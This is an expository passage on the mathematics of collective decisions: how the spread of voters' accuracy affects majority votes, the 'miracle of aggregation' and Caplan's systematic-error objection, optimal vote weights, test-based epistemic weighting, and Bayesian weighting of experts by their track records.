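In this example, 30% of voters are informed and 70% are uninformed. The informed voters' hit rates follow Beta(16,4), with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.087. The uninformed voters' hit rates follow Beta(20,20), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.078. Hit rates across the whole electorate follow a mixture of the two distributions.

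### The mean and variance of a mixture

Let group g make up a share s_g of the population, with mean hit rate μ_g and variance σ_g². The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the group means:

μ = Σ s_g μ_g.

A voter's distance from μ has two parts, the distance from the mean of the voter's own group and the distance of that group mean from μ. After squaring and averaging, the product of the two parts drops out, because within each group the distances from the group mean average to zero. That leaves

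σ² = Σ s_g σ_g² + Σ s_g (μ_g − μ)².

The first sum is the variance within groups and the second is the variance between them. With two groups, the between-group term simplifies to s(1 − s) times the squared gap between the group means, where s is the share of either group.

In the example, μ = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. The within-group term is 0.3 × 0.00762 + 0.7 × 0.00610 = 0.0066, and the between-group term is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.0189. The total variance is 0.0255 and the standard deviation is 0.16, about twice that of either group. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the gap between the groups.

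A researcher who knew only the mean and the variance could fit a single Beta distribution to them. Since σ² = μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1), the sum α + β is 0.2419/0.0255 − 1 = 8.5, which gives roughly Beta(5.0, 3.5). This curve has one peak, at (5.0 − 1)/(8.5 − 2) = 0.62, between the two groups of voters. The true density has peaks near 0.5 and 0.83 and a dip near 0.69. The fitted curve puts 22% of voters at a hit rate between 0.6 and 0.7, but the true share is 10%. It also puts 29% of voters below 1/2, while the true share is 35%.

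The fitted curve would therefore mislead anyone trying to identify the informed voters or to judge one voter from a few past answers, but it does not distort predictions of how a majority vote among many voters will turn out.

### Why a majority vote depends on the mean

The probability that a majority of randomly drawn voters is correct depends only on the mean of the hit-rate distribution, as it does for jurors who each draw a separate hit rate. A random sample of 101 voters from the example reaches a correct majority 96.6% of the time, as would 101 voters from the fitted Beta(5.0, 3.5) or 101 voters who all had a hit rate of 0.59.

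The result changes slightly if the membership is fixed. The committee with hit rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 has a mean of 0.7, and its majority is right 79.2% of the time. If each of the three voters instead had a one-in-three chance of a 0.9 hit rate and otherwise had a rate of 0.6, the majority would be right with probability 3 × 0.7² − 2 × 0.7³ = 78.4%. Drawing members at random adds luck, because the committee may end up with no strong member. The number of correct votes among n random draws has variance nμ(1 − μ). For a fixed group the variance is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is smaller by n times the variance of the members' hit rates. If 101 voters had hit rates spread exactly as in the mixture, their majority would be right about 97.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for 101 voters drawn at random.

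*More, better or different?* connects this advantage to a 1956 theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding about the best group with a given average. With three members and an average of 0.7, hit rates of 1, 1 and 0.1 produce a majority that is always right. The paper warns against reading this as a benefit of diversity, because the advantage comes from the better-than-average members that any mixed group must contain.

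The paper states that unequal hit rates have an advantage over equal ones for every average above 1/2, but there are exceptions close to 1/2. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give the example of a group with hit rates of 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Its average is 0.52, yet the majority is right only if at least one of the weak members is, which has probability 1 − 0.72² = 0.48. Three voters with hit rates of 0.52 would reach 0.53. Owen, Grofman and Feld calculate that equal hit rates are the worst case only when the average exceeds roughly 1/2 + 0.4/n for n voters, which is about 0.63 for three voters and 0.504 for 101.

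These oddities fade as groups grow. Owen and colleagues prove that with independent votes and an average hit rate above 1/2, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 however the hit rates are distributed. With an average below 1/2, it tends to 0. With an average of exactly 1/2, the limit depends on the distribution and can lie anywhere between 0.39 and 0.61. The upper limit is reached when (n − 1)/2 voters are always wrong and the other (n + 1)/2 each have a hit rate of n/(n + 1). The majority is then right only if every voter in the second group is right. The probability of this is (1 − 1/(n + 1))^((n+1)/2), which approaches e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61.

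The average hit rate may even approach 1/2 as the electorate grows, provided that it does so slowly enough. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, worked out the exact conditions under which the theorem holds for voters with unequal hit rates. One sufficient condition is that the average's excess over 1/2, multiplied by √n, grows without limit. In an electorate of informed voters and coin-flippers, this condition holds when the number of informed voters grows faster than the square root of the total. In an electorate of a million, 4,000 voters with a hit rate of 0.8 would produce a correct majority 99% of the time if everyone else flipped a coin.

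### Coin-flippers and the miracle of aggregation

The margin is the number of correct votes minus the number of wrong ones. A voter with hit rate p adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, the voter's edge, to the expected margin and 1 − (2p − 1)² to the variance of the margin. A coin-flipper, with p = 1/2, therefore adds nothing to the expected margin and 1 to the variance.

Thirty informed voters with a hit rate of 0.8 have an expected margin of 30 × 0.6 = 18 and a variance of 30 × 0.64 = 19.2. Their majority is right 99.99% of the time. If 70 coin-flippers join them, the expected margin is still 18, but the variance rises to 89.2, a standard deviation of 9.4, and the majority is right about 97% of the time. With 270 coin-flippers this falls to 86%, and with 970 to 72%. The coin-flippers' votes cancel out on average, but in any one election their random imbalance can exceed the informed voters' margin.

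The noise shrinks relative to the size of the electorate, however. If the informed share stays fixed while the electorate grows, the expected margin grows in proportion to n and its standard deviation only in proportion to √n. Political scientists call the result the *miracle of aggregation*. Caplan illustrates it in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* with an electorate in which 1% of the voters are well informed and 99% vote at random. Each candidate can expect about 49.5% of the total vote from the random voters, so the informed 1% decide the election. Surveys have long found voters to be poorly informed. Caplan reports, for example, that about half of Americans do not know that each state has two senators. If the miracle holds, those surveys are weak evidence about how well democracy works.

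Caplan accepts the mathematics but rejects the premise that the errors are random. He argues that the public makes *systematic* errors about economics, meaning errors that lean one way. In his view, people underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, equate prosperity with employment, and are too pessimistic about the economy. He writes in *Majorities Against Utility* (2008) that voters' errors "compound rather than cancel". In the terms used here, he argues that uninformed voters have a hit rate below 1/2 on such questions.

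When the informed group is small, the miracle of aggregation fails if the other voters lean even slightly toward the wrong answer. Let a share s of voters be informed, with edge e, and let the rest have an edge of −b. The average edge is se − (1 − s)b, so the majority tends toward the right answer only if se is larger than (1 − s)b. If perfect voters make up 1% of the electorate, b must be below 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101, so the other 99% need a hit rate above about 0.495. The table shows the result when their hit rate is 0.49.

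| Voters | Correct majority if the other 99% flip coins | Correct majority if the other 99% have a hit rate of 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With 10,000 voters, for example, the 100 perfect voters add 100 to the expected margin, and the other 9,900, each correct with probability 0.49, subtract 9,900 × 0.02 = 198. The expected margin is −98 and its standard deviation is 99.5. A bias of one percentage point, too small to notice in any individual, therefore lowers the probability of a correct majority from about 84% to about 16%.

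The electorate with 30% informed voters is much more robust. Its informed voters contribute 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the average edge, so the result would reverse only if the uninformed majority had an edge below −0.18/0.7 = −0.257, or a hit rate below 0.37.

Caplan's evidence on how often hit rates fall that low has limits. It covers beliefs about economics, and he only suspects that the same is true of other subjects. It also takes economists' views as the correct answers, which someone who distrusts economists will dispute. Defenders of the miracle cite the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, where the studio audience's most popular answer was right 91% of the time. But those questions have four options, so wrong guesses are split among three answers, and a small informed group wins more easily than it would in a yes-or-no vote. The questions are also rarely about policy issues such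 as tariffs. The dispute is over whether the uninformed voters' average edge is positive or negative on the question at hand, and that can differ from one ballot to the next.

Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks what to expect before seeing any evidence about the voters. He supposes that each voter draws a hit rate from some distribution with a mean of 1/2, which favours neither knowledge nor error. He proves that there is then zero probability of getting an electorate whose majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows. This is true even if a fixed share of voters is perfect, because other voters who are mostly wrong offset them.

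When voters' reliabilities follow the flat distribution Beta(1,1), adding voters does not push the majority's accuracy toward 0% or 100%. A voter who is correct with probability p has an edge of 2p − 1. The average edge of n voters is close to zero but not exactly zero, with a standard deviation of √(1/(3n)). If a correct vote counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the random noise in the average vote has a standard deviation of √(2/(3n)). Both standard deviations shrink at the same rate as n grows, so their ratio stays constant. About two-thirds of large electorates drawn this way have an accuracy between 24% and 76%.

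If the mean of the distribution is above 1/2, Romaniega Sancho finds instead that the majority's accuracy tends to 1 with probability 1. If the mean is below 1/2, the majority almost surely ends up choosing the wrong answer. A mean of exactly 1/2 is a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing about the voters, but even weak evidence about them moves the conclusion to one of these two results.

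### What better weights can gain

Majority vote uses only the average edge and ignores everything else about the distribution of hit rates. A rule that gave informed voters more weight could use the spread as well. Suppose that a voter with edge e gets weight w, and score each vote +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The weighted margin is the sum of these scores times the weights. One voter contributes E[we] to it on average, where E denotes the average over the population, and the average square of the contribution is E[w²]. Define the *signal per voter* as

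S = (E[we])² / E[w²].

The variance of one contribution is E[w²] − (E[we])². For large n the sum is approximately normal, so the probability of a correct decision is about

Φ(√(nS/(1 − S))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With equal weights, w = 1 and S is the squared average edge, (2μ − 1)².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the highest possible S. It states that (E[we])² is at most E[w²] × E[e²], with equality when w is proportional to e. So S is at most E[e²], and the weights that reach this value are proportional to the edge. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Since e = 2p − 1 has mean 2μ − 1 and variance 4σ², the two rules compare as follows:

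majority vote: S = (2μ − 1)²

best weights: S = (2μ − 1)² + 4σ².

In the example, majority vote has a signal of 0.18² = 0.0324. The best weights raise it to 0.0324 + 4 × 0.02545 = 0.134, more than four times as much. Reaching 99% accuracy takes about 160 voters under majority vote and about 35 under the best weights. Three-quarters of the gain in signal comes from the between-group variance. A chair who knew only which group each voter belonged to, and counted just the informed votes, would get a signal of 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.108.

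For moderate hit rates, these weights are close to the log-odds weights of Nitzan and Paroush, which are the best for a committee whose members' hit rates are known. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) shows that weights proportional to the edge are the first term in a series expansion of the log-odds weights around 1/2. For yes-or-no questions, log(p/(1 − p)) is approximately 2(2p − 1). The two are 0.405 and 0.4 at a hit rate of 0.6, 1.39 and 1.2 at 0.8, and 2.20 and 1.6 at 0.9, so edge weights somewhat undervalue the very best voters.

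Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, prove that if n voters have fixed hit rates and their votes are weighted by log-odds, the error rate falls roughly as e^(−nI), where I is the average of −log(2√(p(1 − p))) over the voters' hit rates p. They also show that the corresponding exponent for majority vote, J, is never larger than I and equals it only if all the voters have the same hit rate. If 30% of voters have a hit rate of exactly 0.8 and the rest flip coins, I is 0.3 × 0.223 = 0.067 and J is 0.018, so majority vote would need 3.7 times as many voters as the weighted vote to reach the same very low error rate.

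The formula for I and the squared edge are both symmetric around 1/2, because the best weights reverse the answers of voters whose hit rate is below 1/2. For the same reason, the best weights still work under the systematic errors that defeat majority vote. A voter with a hit rate of 0.49 gets a slightly negative weight and so contributes a small amount of information.

Weighting has the greatest advantage over majority vote when a few voters are excellent and the rest guess. In a crowd where a share q of the workers is perfect and the rest guess, the average edge is q, so majority vote has a signal of q² and the best weights have a signal of q. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* shows that, in the worst case, the number of answers needed per question grows in proportion to 1/q² under majority vote but only 1/q under a good weighting method. In the paper's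 experiment, 28 online workers answered 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third, and their estimated average squared edge was 0.175. A majority vote in such a crowd could have a signal anywhere from 0.175² = 0.031, if a few workers were perfect and the others guessed, to 0.175, if all were equally good.

Comparisons of this kind can exaggerate the gap in error rates when they rest on upper bounds. For a group in which half the members are always right and half guess, *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) derives error bounds of e^(−n/8) for majority vote and e^(−n/4) when the hit rates are known. For 20 people the bounds are 0.08 and 0.007, a tenfold difference, but both are far above the true error rates. The ten guessers can at most tie the ten perfect voters, and only if all ten guess wrong, which happens with probability 1 in 1,024.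 With ties broken at random, majority vote is wrong about 0.05% of the time, and someone who knew the hit rates would never be wrong.

Weighting votes also helps in small groups, and it can make use of members who are only slightly better than a coin flip. Romaniega Sancho gives the example of five voters with hit rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one expert is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote is right 87.7% of the time. Weights of 1/3 for each expert and 1/9 for each of the others raise this to 92.7%. With these weights, the experts decide when they agree, and a majority of the three weaker members decides when they don't. The accuracy is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927, where 0.81 is the probability that both experts are right, 0.18 is the probability that they disagree, and 0.648 is the accuracy of a majority of the weaker members.

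An obvious objection to using the best weights in a real election is that they would count some citizens' votes against the candidates those citizens chose. Romaniega Sancho therefore studies weights that range from 1 to a fixed maximum, rise with the voter's hit rate, and include random measurement error. He proves that if a positive share of voters is better than a coin flip, sufficiently steep and accurate weights of this kind make a large electorate almost surely right, even when its average hit rate is below 1/2. In the example with 1% perfect voters and 99% at 0.49, the informed votes must count more than 1.98 times as much as the others.

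### Weights from a short test

All these rules need an estimate of each voter's hit rate. Enrico Manfredi proposes a way to get one in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*. Participants write multiple-choice questions about the issue on the ballot, and other participants rate each question for relevance, clarity, neutrality, accuracy and difficulty. The organisers discard questions with low ratings. Everyone then takes a short test of questions they neither wrote nor reviewed, and their score determines the weight of their vote on that issue.

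A voter loses 1/(q − 1) of a point for a wrong answer on a question with q options, so random guessing scores zero on average. The score has a small positive minimum. Manfredi divides the score by the number of questions to get a number s between 0 and 1, and considers three formulas for the weight. The linear weight is s itself. The power weight is sᵏ, where a larger k favours high scorers more strongly. The regularized log-odds weight is log((s + ε)/(1 − s + ε)), where the small constant ε keeps the weight finite. With ε = 0.01, nobody's weight can exceed log 101 ≈ 4.6.

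His main theoretical result is that such weights always increase the expected margin. Scale the weights so that they average 1, which changes no decision. Then

E[we] = E[e] + Cov(w, e),

because the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. Equal weights produce E[e]. If the weight never falls as the hit rate rises, w and e tend to be high together, so the covariance cannot be negative. It is positive whenever hit rates differ and the weights respond to the differences.

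A higher expected margin does not guarantee a more accurate decision, since unequal weights also add noise. Suppose half the voters have a hit rate of 0.79 and half 0.81, and their weights are 0.1 and 1.9 respectively. The expected contribution per voter rises from 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 1.9 × 0.62 = 0.618. But the average squared weight rises from 1 to 1.81, so the signal per voter falls from 0.36 to 0.618²/1.81 = 0.21. This is roughly equivalent to discarding nearly half the voters, even though the favoured voters are barely better than the others. Manfredi acknowledges that he has no general proof of higher accuracy, only the condition that the expected margin must grow by a larger factor than its standard deviation.

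He checks numerically how often that happens, using the normal approximation for 501 voters and ten-question tests. In one set of calculations the hit rates follow Beta distributions with various means and standard deviations. In the other they come from three equal groups, each with a standard deviation of 0.12. The middle group has a mean of 0.5, and the other two have means that vary, one below 0.5 and one above. Linear weights help most when the average hit rate is close to 1/2 and the hit rates vary a good deal. Regularized log-odds weights bring larger gains over a wider range. When the average is well above 1/2, 501 equal votes are already almost always right, so weighting can add little. He describes the gains as modest with Beta-distributed hit rates and potentially much larger with three groups.

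If the three groups have mean hit rates of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.72, the overall mean is 0.507 and a majority of 501 voters is right 62% of the time. With linear weights, E[we] = E[p(2p − 1)] = 0.0944. If each voter's weight is the share of correct answers on a ten-question test as hard as the ballot question, E[w²] is 0.321, the signal per voter is 0.0944²/0.321 = 0.028, and the weighted vote is right more than 99.9% of the time. For linear weights the result depends only on the mean and variance of the hit rates. Separate groups matter because they increase the variance, and a single-peaked population with the same mean and variance would gain just as much.

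The same calculation for the electorate with 30% informed voters shows how much of the possible gain a short test can capture:

| Weight of a vote | Signal per voter | Voters needed for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.032 | 162 |
| Share correct on ten questions | 0.062 | 81 |
| Regularized log-odds of that share | 0.079 | 63 |
| 1 if informed, 0 if not | 0.108 | 45 |
| Edge, known exactly | 0.134 | 35 |

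The ten-question test cuts the number of voters needed by at least half, but much of the information is lost because scores depend partly on luck. An uninformed voter gets seven or more answers right about 20% of the time. Manfredi's formula for accuracy leaves out this luck because it treats the weight as a function of the hit rate alone.

The table also assumes that the weight depends on the plain share of correct answers. With the penalty for guessing, the regularized log-odds formula can give a fairly well-informed voter a negative weight. Someone who gets six out of ten four-option questions right knows much more than a guesser, who would average 2.5. But the penalty lowers the score to 6 − 4/3 = 4.67, so s is 0.467 and the weight is log(0.477/0.543) = −0.13. This person's vote would count for the other side. Manfredi acknowledges that low scores can produce negative weights and recommends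 the linear or power formula to anyone who wants to avoid them. But the problem here is the scale, because a score of one half on his test does not correspond to a hit rate of one half on a yes-or-no question.

He lists other limits. The analysis ignores strategic behaviour, but participants write and rate the questions themselves, so a faction could fill the test with questions that its supporters find easy. The analysis also assumes that votes are independent, but if well-informed people share an error, giving them more weight could amplify it. Nobody has yet established that questions written by participants measure what voters know about the issue. Greater accuracy does not by itself justify giving some citizens more influence than others, though the procedure makes the trade-off explicit and measurable.

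## A committee whose members have track records

A long-standing committee has usually answered many questions whose answers are now known. Suppose expert i answered mᵢ of them and got kᵢ right, and the chair wants to use these records to weight the experts' votes on a new question. Suppose also that the experts err independently, that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that each expert's hit rate is the same on old and new questions. Berend and Kontorovich (2015) worked out how the chair should set the weights in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, the journal version of their paper on weighted majorities.

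### The benchmark: known hit rates

A chair who knew the hit rates would use log-odds weights, and the vote would then be wrong with probability at most e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is the committee potential. Berend and Kontorovich also prove that the error probability is at least 3/(4(1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ))). For the committee with hit rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, Φ is 0.96, so the bounds are 0.2% and 62%, and the actual error probability is 10%.

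The limits are far apart because Φ does not determine the error. One expert at 0.9 has a potential Φ of 0.88 and errs 10% of the time. Twenty-one experts at 0.6 have nearly the same potential, 0.85, but their majority errs about 17% of the time. Later bounds therefore use the product of 2√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) over the members. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) collects and extends these bounds. With even prior odds, the error is at most half this product, and at least that upper limit times e^(−½√(Σwᵢ²)). For the committee of three, the product is 0.6 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.576, and the limits are 9.3% and 28.8%.

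Kontorovich and Avital also let an expert's hit rate depend on the true answer, as Bienaymé wanted for jurors. If a radiologist recognises 90% of tumours and clears 60% of healthy scans, a yes multiplies the odds of a tumour by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 and a no divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. To use both rates, a chair has to split each track record by the true answer, which leaves less data for estimating each rate.

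### Why raw scores fail on short records

The obvious estimate of an expert's unknown hit rate is k/m, the fraction of past votes the expert got right. This *plug-in rule* gives the weight log(k/(m − k)), so an expert who got three out of three right receives log(3/0), which is infinite. No number of colleagues with long, good but imperfect records could outvote this person. If two such experts disagree, the weighted sum becomes infinity minus infinity, which Berend and Kontorovich count as an error.

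In a pool of experts whose true hit rates follow Beta(6,4), 25.5% get three out of three right and receive a weight of plus infinity, and 9.1% get all three wrong and receive a weight of minus infinity. A committee of five from this pool has at least one infinite weight 88% of the time. The experts with perfect records have an average true hit rate of 0.69.

Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule is best for every possible set of hit rates, so a chair who assumes nothing about the experts has no optimal way to use their records. They analyse a *cautious rule* that gives a weight of k/m − 1/2 to an expert who got k of m past questions right. They prove that the rule's error goes to zero as the number n of experts grows if the sum of (pᵢ − 1/2)², divided by √n, grows without limit, where pᵢ is the hit rate of expert i. The rule works even when each record consists of one question, but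 it gives too little weight to an outstanding expert. Someone who got 1,000 out of 1,000 right has a weight of 0.5, which three experts who each got 40 out of 60 right can match together.

The plug-in rule recovers once the records are long, but the proven guarantees require a lot of data. To be 95% sure that the weights of five experts with hit rates of 0.6 all lie within 0.5 of the true ones, the first guarantee requires more than 1,300 questions per expert. A normal approximation suggests that about 110 would be enough. A second guarantee does not require the chair to know the true hit rates. The chair computes the potential from the scores, uses the plug-in rule if the result is large enough, and otherwise uses the cautious rule. The probability of passing this check and still being wrong is at most δ, but δ cannot be smaller than the sum of 1/√mᵢ. With five experts and δ = 5%, each record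 would need 10,000 questions.

### The best rule under a Beta prior

The chair can use knowledge of the pool that the experts come from to estimate each expert's hit rate. Suppose each hit rate is an independent draw from Beta(α, β). After an expert gets k of m answers right, the chair's distribution for that expert's hit rate is Beta(α + k, β + m − k), with mean (α + k)/(α + β + m).

The log-odds weight came from comparing how probable the votes are if the truth is yes and if it is no. The same comparison works here, except that each probability is now an average over the unknown hit rates. Because the hit rates are separate draws, the average of a product over the experts is the product of the averages, and each expert enters only through the mean of the updated distribution. The total number of pseudo-counts α + β + m cancels from the ratio. With A for the experts who vote yes and B for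 those who vote no, this leaves

odds of yes = ∏ over A of (αᵢ + kᵢ)/(βᵢ + mᵢ − kᵢ), divided by the same product over B.

So the best weight is

wᵢ = log((αᵢ + kᵢ)/(βᵢ + mᵢ − kᵢ)),

the log-odds of the updated mean. Berend and Kontorovich prove that no other way of using the votes and the records has a lower error probability, averaged over the pool. As the records grow, the weights approach the true log-odds weights.

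The table applies this *Beta rule* to three experts from the Beta(6,4) pool: a newcomer, a veteran and a laggard.

| Expert | Record | Weight from raw score | Updated distribution | Mean hit rate | Weight under the Beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 3 of 3 | infinite | Beta(9,4) | 0.69 | log(9/4) = 0.81 |
| Veteran | 40 of 60 | 0.69 | Beta(46,24) | 0.66 | log(46/24) = 0.65 |
| Laggard | 12 of 30 | −0.41 | Beta(18,22) | 0.45 | log(18/22) = −0.20 |

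The newcomer still counts for more than the veteran, but two veterans can now outvote one newcomer. If the newcomer and the laggard vote yes and the veteran votes no, the log-odds of yes are 0.81 − 0.20 − 0.65 = −0.04. The chair should therefore go against the majority and answer no, with 51% confidence.

The reliability of such a figure depends on the estimates behind it. Estimates are right on average if, for example, experts rated 0.7 have an average hit rate of 0.7. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the accuracy the chair computes from such estimates equals the accuracy the committee achieves on average, however widely the true hit rates scatter around the estimates. The updated means meet this condition if the Beta distribution describes the pool correctly. Raw scores don't meet it, because experts who score three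 out of three are right 69% of the time, not 100%.

### Voting against an expert

Because the laggard's weight is negative, a chair who follows the rule exactly counts each of the laggard's votes for the opposite side, which gives the reversed votes a hit rate of 0.55. Any two of the newcomer, the veteran and the reversed laggard can then outvote the third. Their mean hit rates are 0.692, 0.657 and 0.55. The newcomer and the veteran are both right with probability 0.455, and exactly one of them is right with probability 0.440, so the committee is right with probability 0.455 + 0.55 × 0.440 = 69.7%. If the chair ignores the laggard, the newcomer decides every vote and the accuracy is 69.2%. An ordinary majority vote, with the laggard's vote counted as cast, is right 65.3% of the time.

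So reversing the laggard's vote gains half a percentage point, but there is a 26% chance that the laggard's true hit rate is above 1/2, in which case reversal does harm. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, observe that experts who learn they have a negative weight may switch their votes, and they examine rules that set negative weights to zero. Bai and colleagues recommend ignoring sources with estimated hit rates below 1/2, because a saboteur who knows that the chair reverses its answers can tell the truth and push the decision the wrong way.

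Ignoring an expert's vote is a sensible default when its weight is near zero, because doing so loses almost no information. But an expert with a well-established hit rate of 0.2 is as informative as one with a hit rate of 0.8. Ignorance alone is unlikely to produce a rate as low as 0.2, so the chair should look for a cause, such as the expert misunderstanding what yes stands for.

### How quickly the record takes over

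The expert's own score has weight m/(α + β + m) in the updated mean, so the record and the prior count equally when m = α + β, which is ten questions for Beta(6,4). The newcomer's score has a weight of 3/13 = 23%, the laggard's 75% and the veteran's 86%. Statisticians call this pull toward the pool's mean *shrinkage*.

The pull toward the pool's mean is stronger when the experts are more alike, because α + β is then larger. In a Beta(20,20) pool, an expert's record carries as much weight as the prior only after forty questions. A stronger pull can also change the ranking of experts. If the pool's mean stays at 0.6 but α + β exceeds about 21, the veteran's estimate overtakes the newcomer's.

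Bai and colleagues give another reason to shrink raw scores. In their calculations for four sources, overestimating a source's hit rate usually reduces the group's accuracy more than underestimating it. They suggest that an overrated source sways many decisions, while an underrated one matters only when the vote is close. Raw scores overestimate the hit rates of sources with short perfect records.

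### A pool with two groups

A single Beta distribution pulls every expert's estimated reliability toward the same point. If the pool consists of an informed and an uninformed group, an expert's record is also evidence of which group they belong to. An example is an expert who got 8 out of 10 right and comes from the mixture used for the electorate, where 30% of experts have reliabilities drawn from Beta(16,4) and 70% from Beta(20,20).

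In a group with distribution Beta(α, β), the probability of k correct answers out of m follows the Beta-binomial distribution,

C(m, k) × B(α + k, β + m − k)/B(α, β).

The probability of 8 hits out of 10 is 0.245 in the informed group and 0.057 in the uninformed group. Multiplying by the group shares gives 0.3 × 0.245 = 0.0734 and 0.7 × 0.057 = 0.0397, so the expert is informed with probability 0.0734/(0.0734 + 0.0397) = 0.65. The usual update within each group gives a mean hit rate of 24/30 = 0.80 for an informed expert and 28/50 = 0.56 for an uninformed one. The overall mean is 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.56 = 0.72.

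The derivation of the best weight used only the mean of each expert's distribution, so it also holds for a mixture. The weight is still the log-odds of the mean, here log(0.716/0.284) = 0.92. The table compares the mixture with Beta(5.0, 3.5), the single beta distribution with the same mean and variance.

| Record | Probability of being informed | Mean hit rate, mixture | Mean hit rate, Beta(5.0, 3.5) |
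|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Each additional correct answer raises the estimate by 0.054 under the single Beta. The mixture's estimate rises most between six and eight correct answers, where the record best distinguishes the groups. An expert with 8 out of 10 correct has four times the weight of one with 6 out of 10 under the mixture, compared with a little over twice the weight under the single Beta.

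The mixture therefore makes a clear difference to individual experts, but much less to a large vote. Suppose the chair gives each voter a weight proportional to their estimated edge after ten questions. The signal per voter is 0.092 with the correct mixture and 0.087 with the single Beta, so reaching 99% accuracy takes 54 voters with the mixture and 57 with the single Beta, about 5% more.

### Simulations with five experts

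Berend and Kontorovich compared the rules on committees of five whose members all had equally long records, running 100,000 trials for each setting. They chose small committees because a large group of slightly competent experts is nearly always right under any reasonable rule.

Their first experiment used fixed hit rates of 0.5025, 0.5074, 0.7368, 0.7728 and 0.9997. These values came from a numerical search for the case where edge-based weights do worst relative to log-odds weights, even when the chair knows the hit rates. A majority vote among these five experts errs 13.5% of the time. Log-odds weights let the near-perfect expert decide and err 0.03% of the time. Weights proportional to the edge let the two middling experts overrule the near-perfect one, so the committee errs about 6% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that the gap between the error rates of edge-based and log-odds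 weights never exceeds 1/16.

When records were very short, the Beta rule, with a flat Beta(1,1) prior, had the lowest error, and the cautious rule beat the plug-in rule. From about 13 questions on, the plug-in rule was the best of the three. The change is due to perfect records, which get infinite weight under the plug-in rule. After three questions, the expert with a hit rate of 0.7728 has a perfect record 46% of the time, and their infinite weight then opposes the near-perfect expert's if they are wrong on the new question. After 13 questions, the weaker expert has a perfect record only 3.5% of the time, and such clashes cause an error on little more than 1% of votes. An infinite weight is also very nearly right for an expert who is almost never wrong. The flat prior gives the near-perfect expert a weight of only log 14 = 2.64 after 13 correct answers, which two colleagues with 12 out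 of 13 could outvote.

In the second experiment, each hit rate was drawn afresh from Beta(1,1) in every trial. The Beta rule now had the correct prior and beat the other two at every record length, as the theorem requires. The plug-in rule needed about 60 questions per expert to overtake the cautious rule, which surprised Berend and Kontorovich. This is again partly because of the extreme records. Under a flat prior every score from 0 to m is equally likely, so the plug-in rule gives infinite weights to a share 2/(m + 1) of experts, which is 18% after ten questions and 3% after sixty.

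Together, the experiments show that a prior is most useful when track records cover fewer than a dozen or so questions. On longer records, a poorly chosen prior can do worse than no prior if the committee has an exceptional member.

### Estimating the prior from many records

A chair rarely knows α and β but can estimate them from the records of many experts. Estimating the prior this way and then applying it to each of the same experts is called *empirical Bayes*.

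Suppose 100 experts each answered ten questions, with an average score of 6 and a variance of 4.36. If they all had a hit rate of 0.6, luck alone would produce a variance of 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4. Differences between the experts account for the rest. The variance of a Beta-binomial distribution is

mμ(1 − μ) × (1 + (m − 1)/(α + β + 1)).

Setting the beta-binomial variance, 2.4[1 + 9/(α + β + 1)], equal to the observed 4.36 gives α + β ≈ 10. With a mean of 0.6, the distribution is Beta(6,4). If the observed variance is no larger than 2.4, the value for equally reliable experts, the records provide no evidence that the experts differ, and the chair should give every vote the same weight.

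Maximum likelihood is the other common method. It chooses the α and β under which the observed scores are most probable.

Both methods need many experts. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, prove that the prior cannot be estimated from a single expert's record. The likelihood of a score of k out of m has no maximum at finite values of α and β. If the record includes both hits and misses, the likelihood keeps rising as α + β grows and the prior mean approaches k/m. The estimated prior then just has the raw score as its mean, and a newcomer with three out of three again gets an infinite weight. Matching moments also fails, because one score cannot determine two parameters.

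With 100 experts answering ten questions each, the estimate of α + β would fall between about 8 and 14 two times out of three, because the variance of the scores is uncertain. With 20 experts, the range is roughly 6 to 28. Between 8 and 14, though, the newcomer's weight falls only from 0.89 to 0.71.

Very short track records can be informative if there are enough of them. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) supposes that someone flips each of many coins twice, and that about a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, a quarter heads then tails, and a quarter tails then heads. Fair coins would produce this pattern, so nearly all of the coins must be close to fair. A coin that landed heads twice has a raw score of 1, but its probability of heads is very likely near 1/2.

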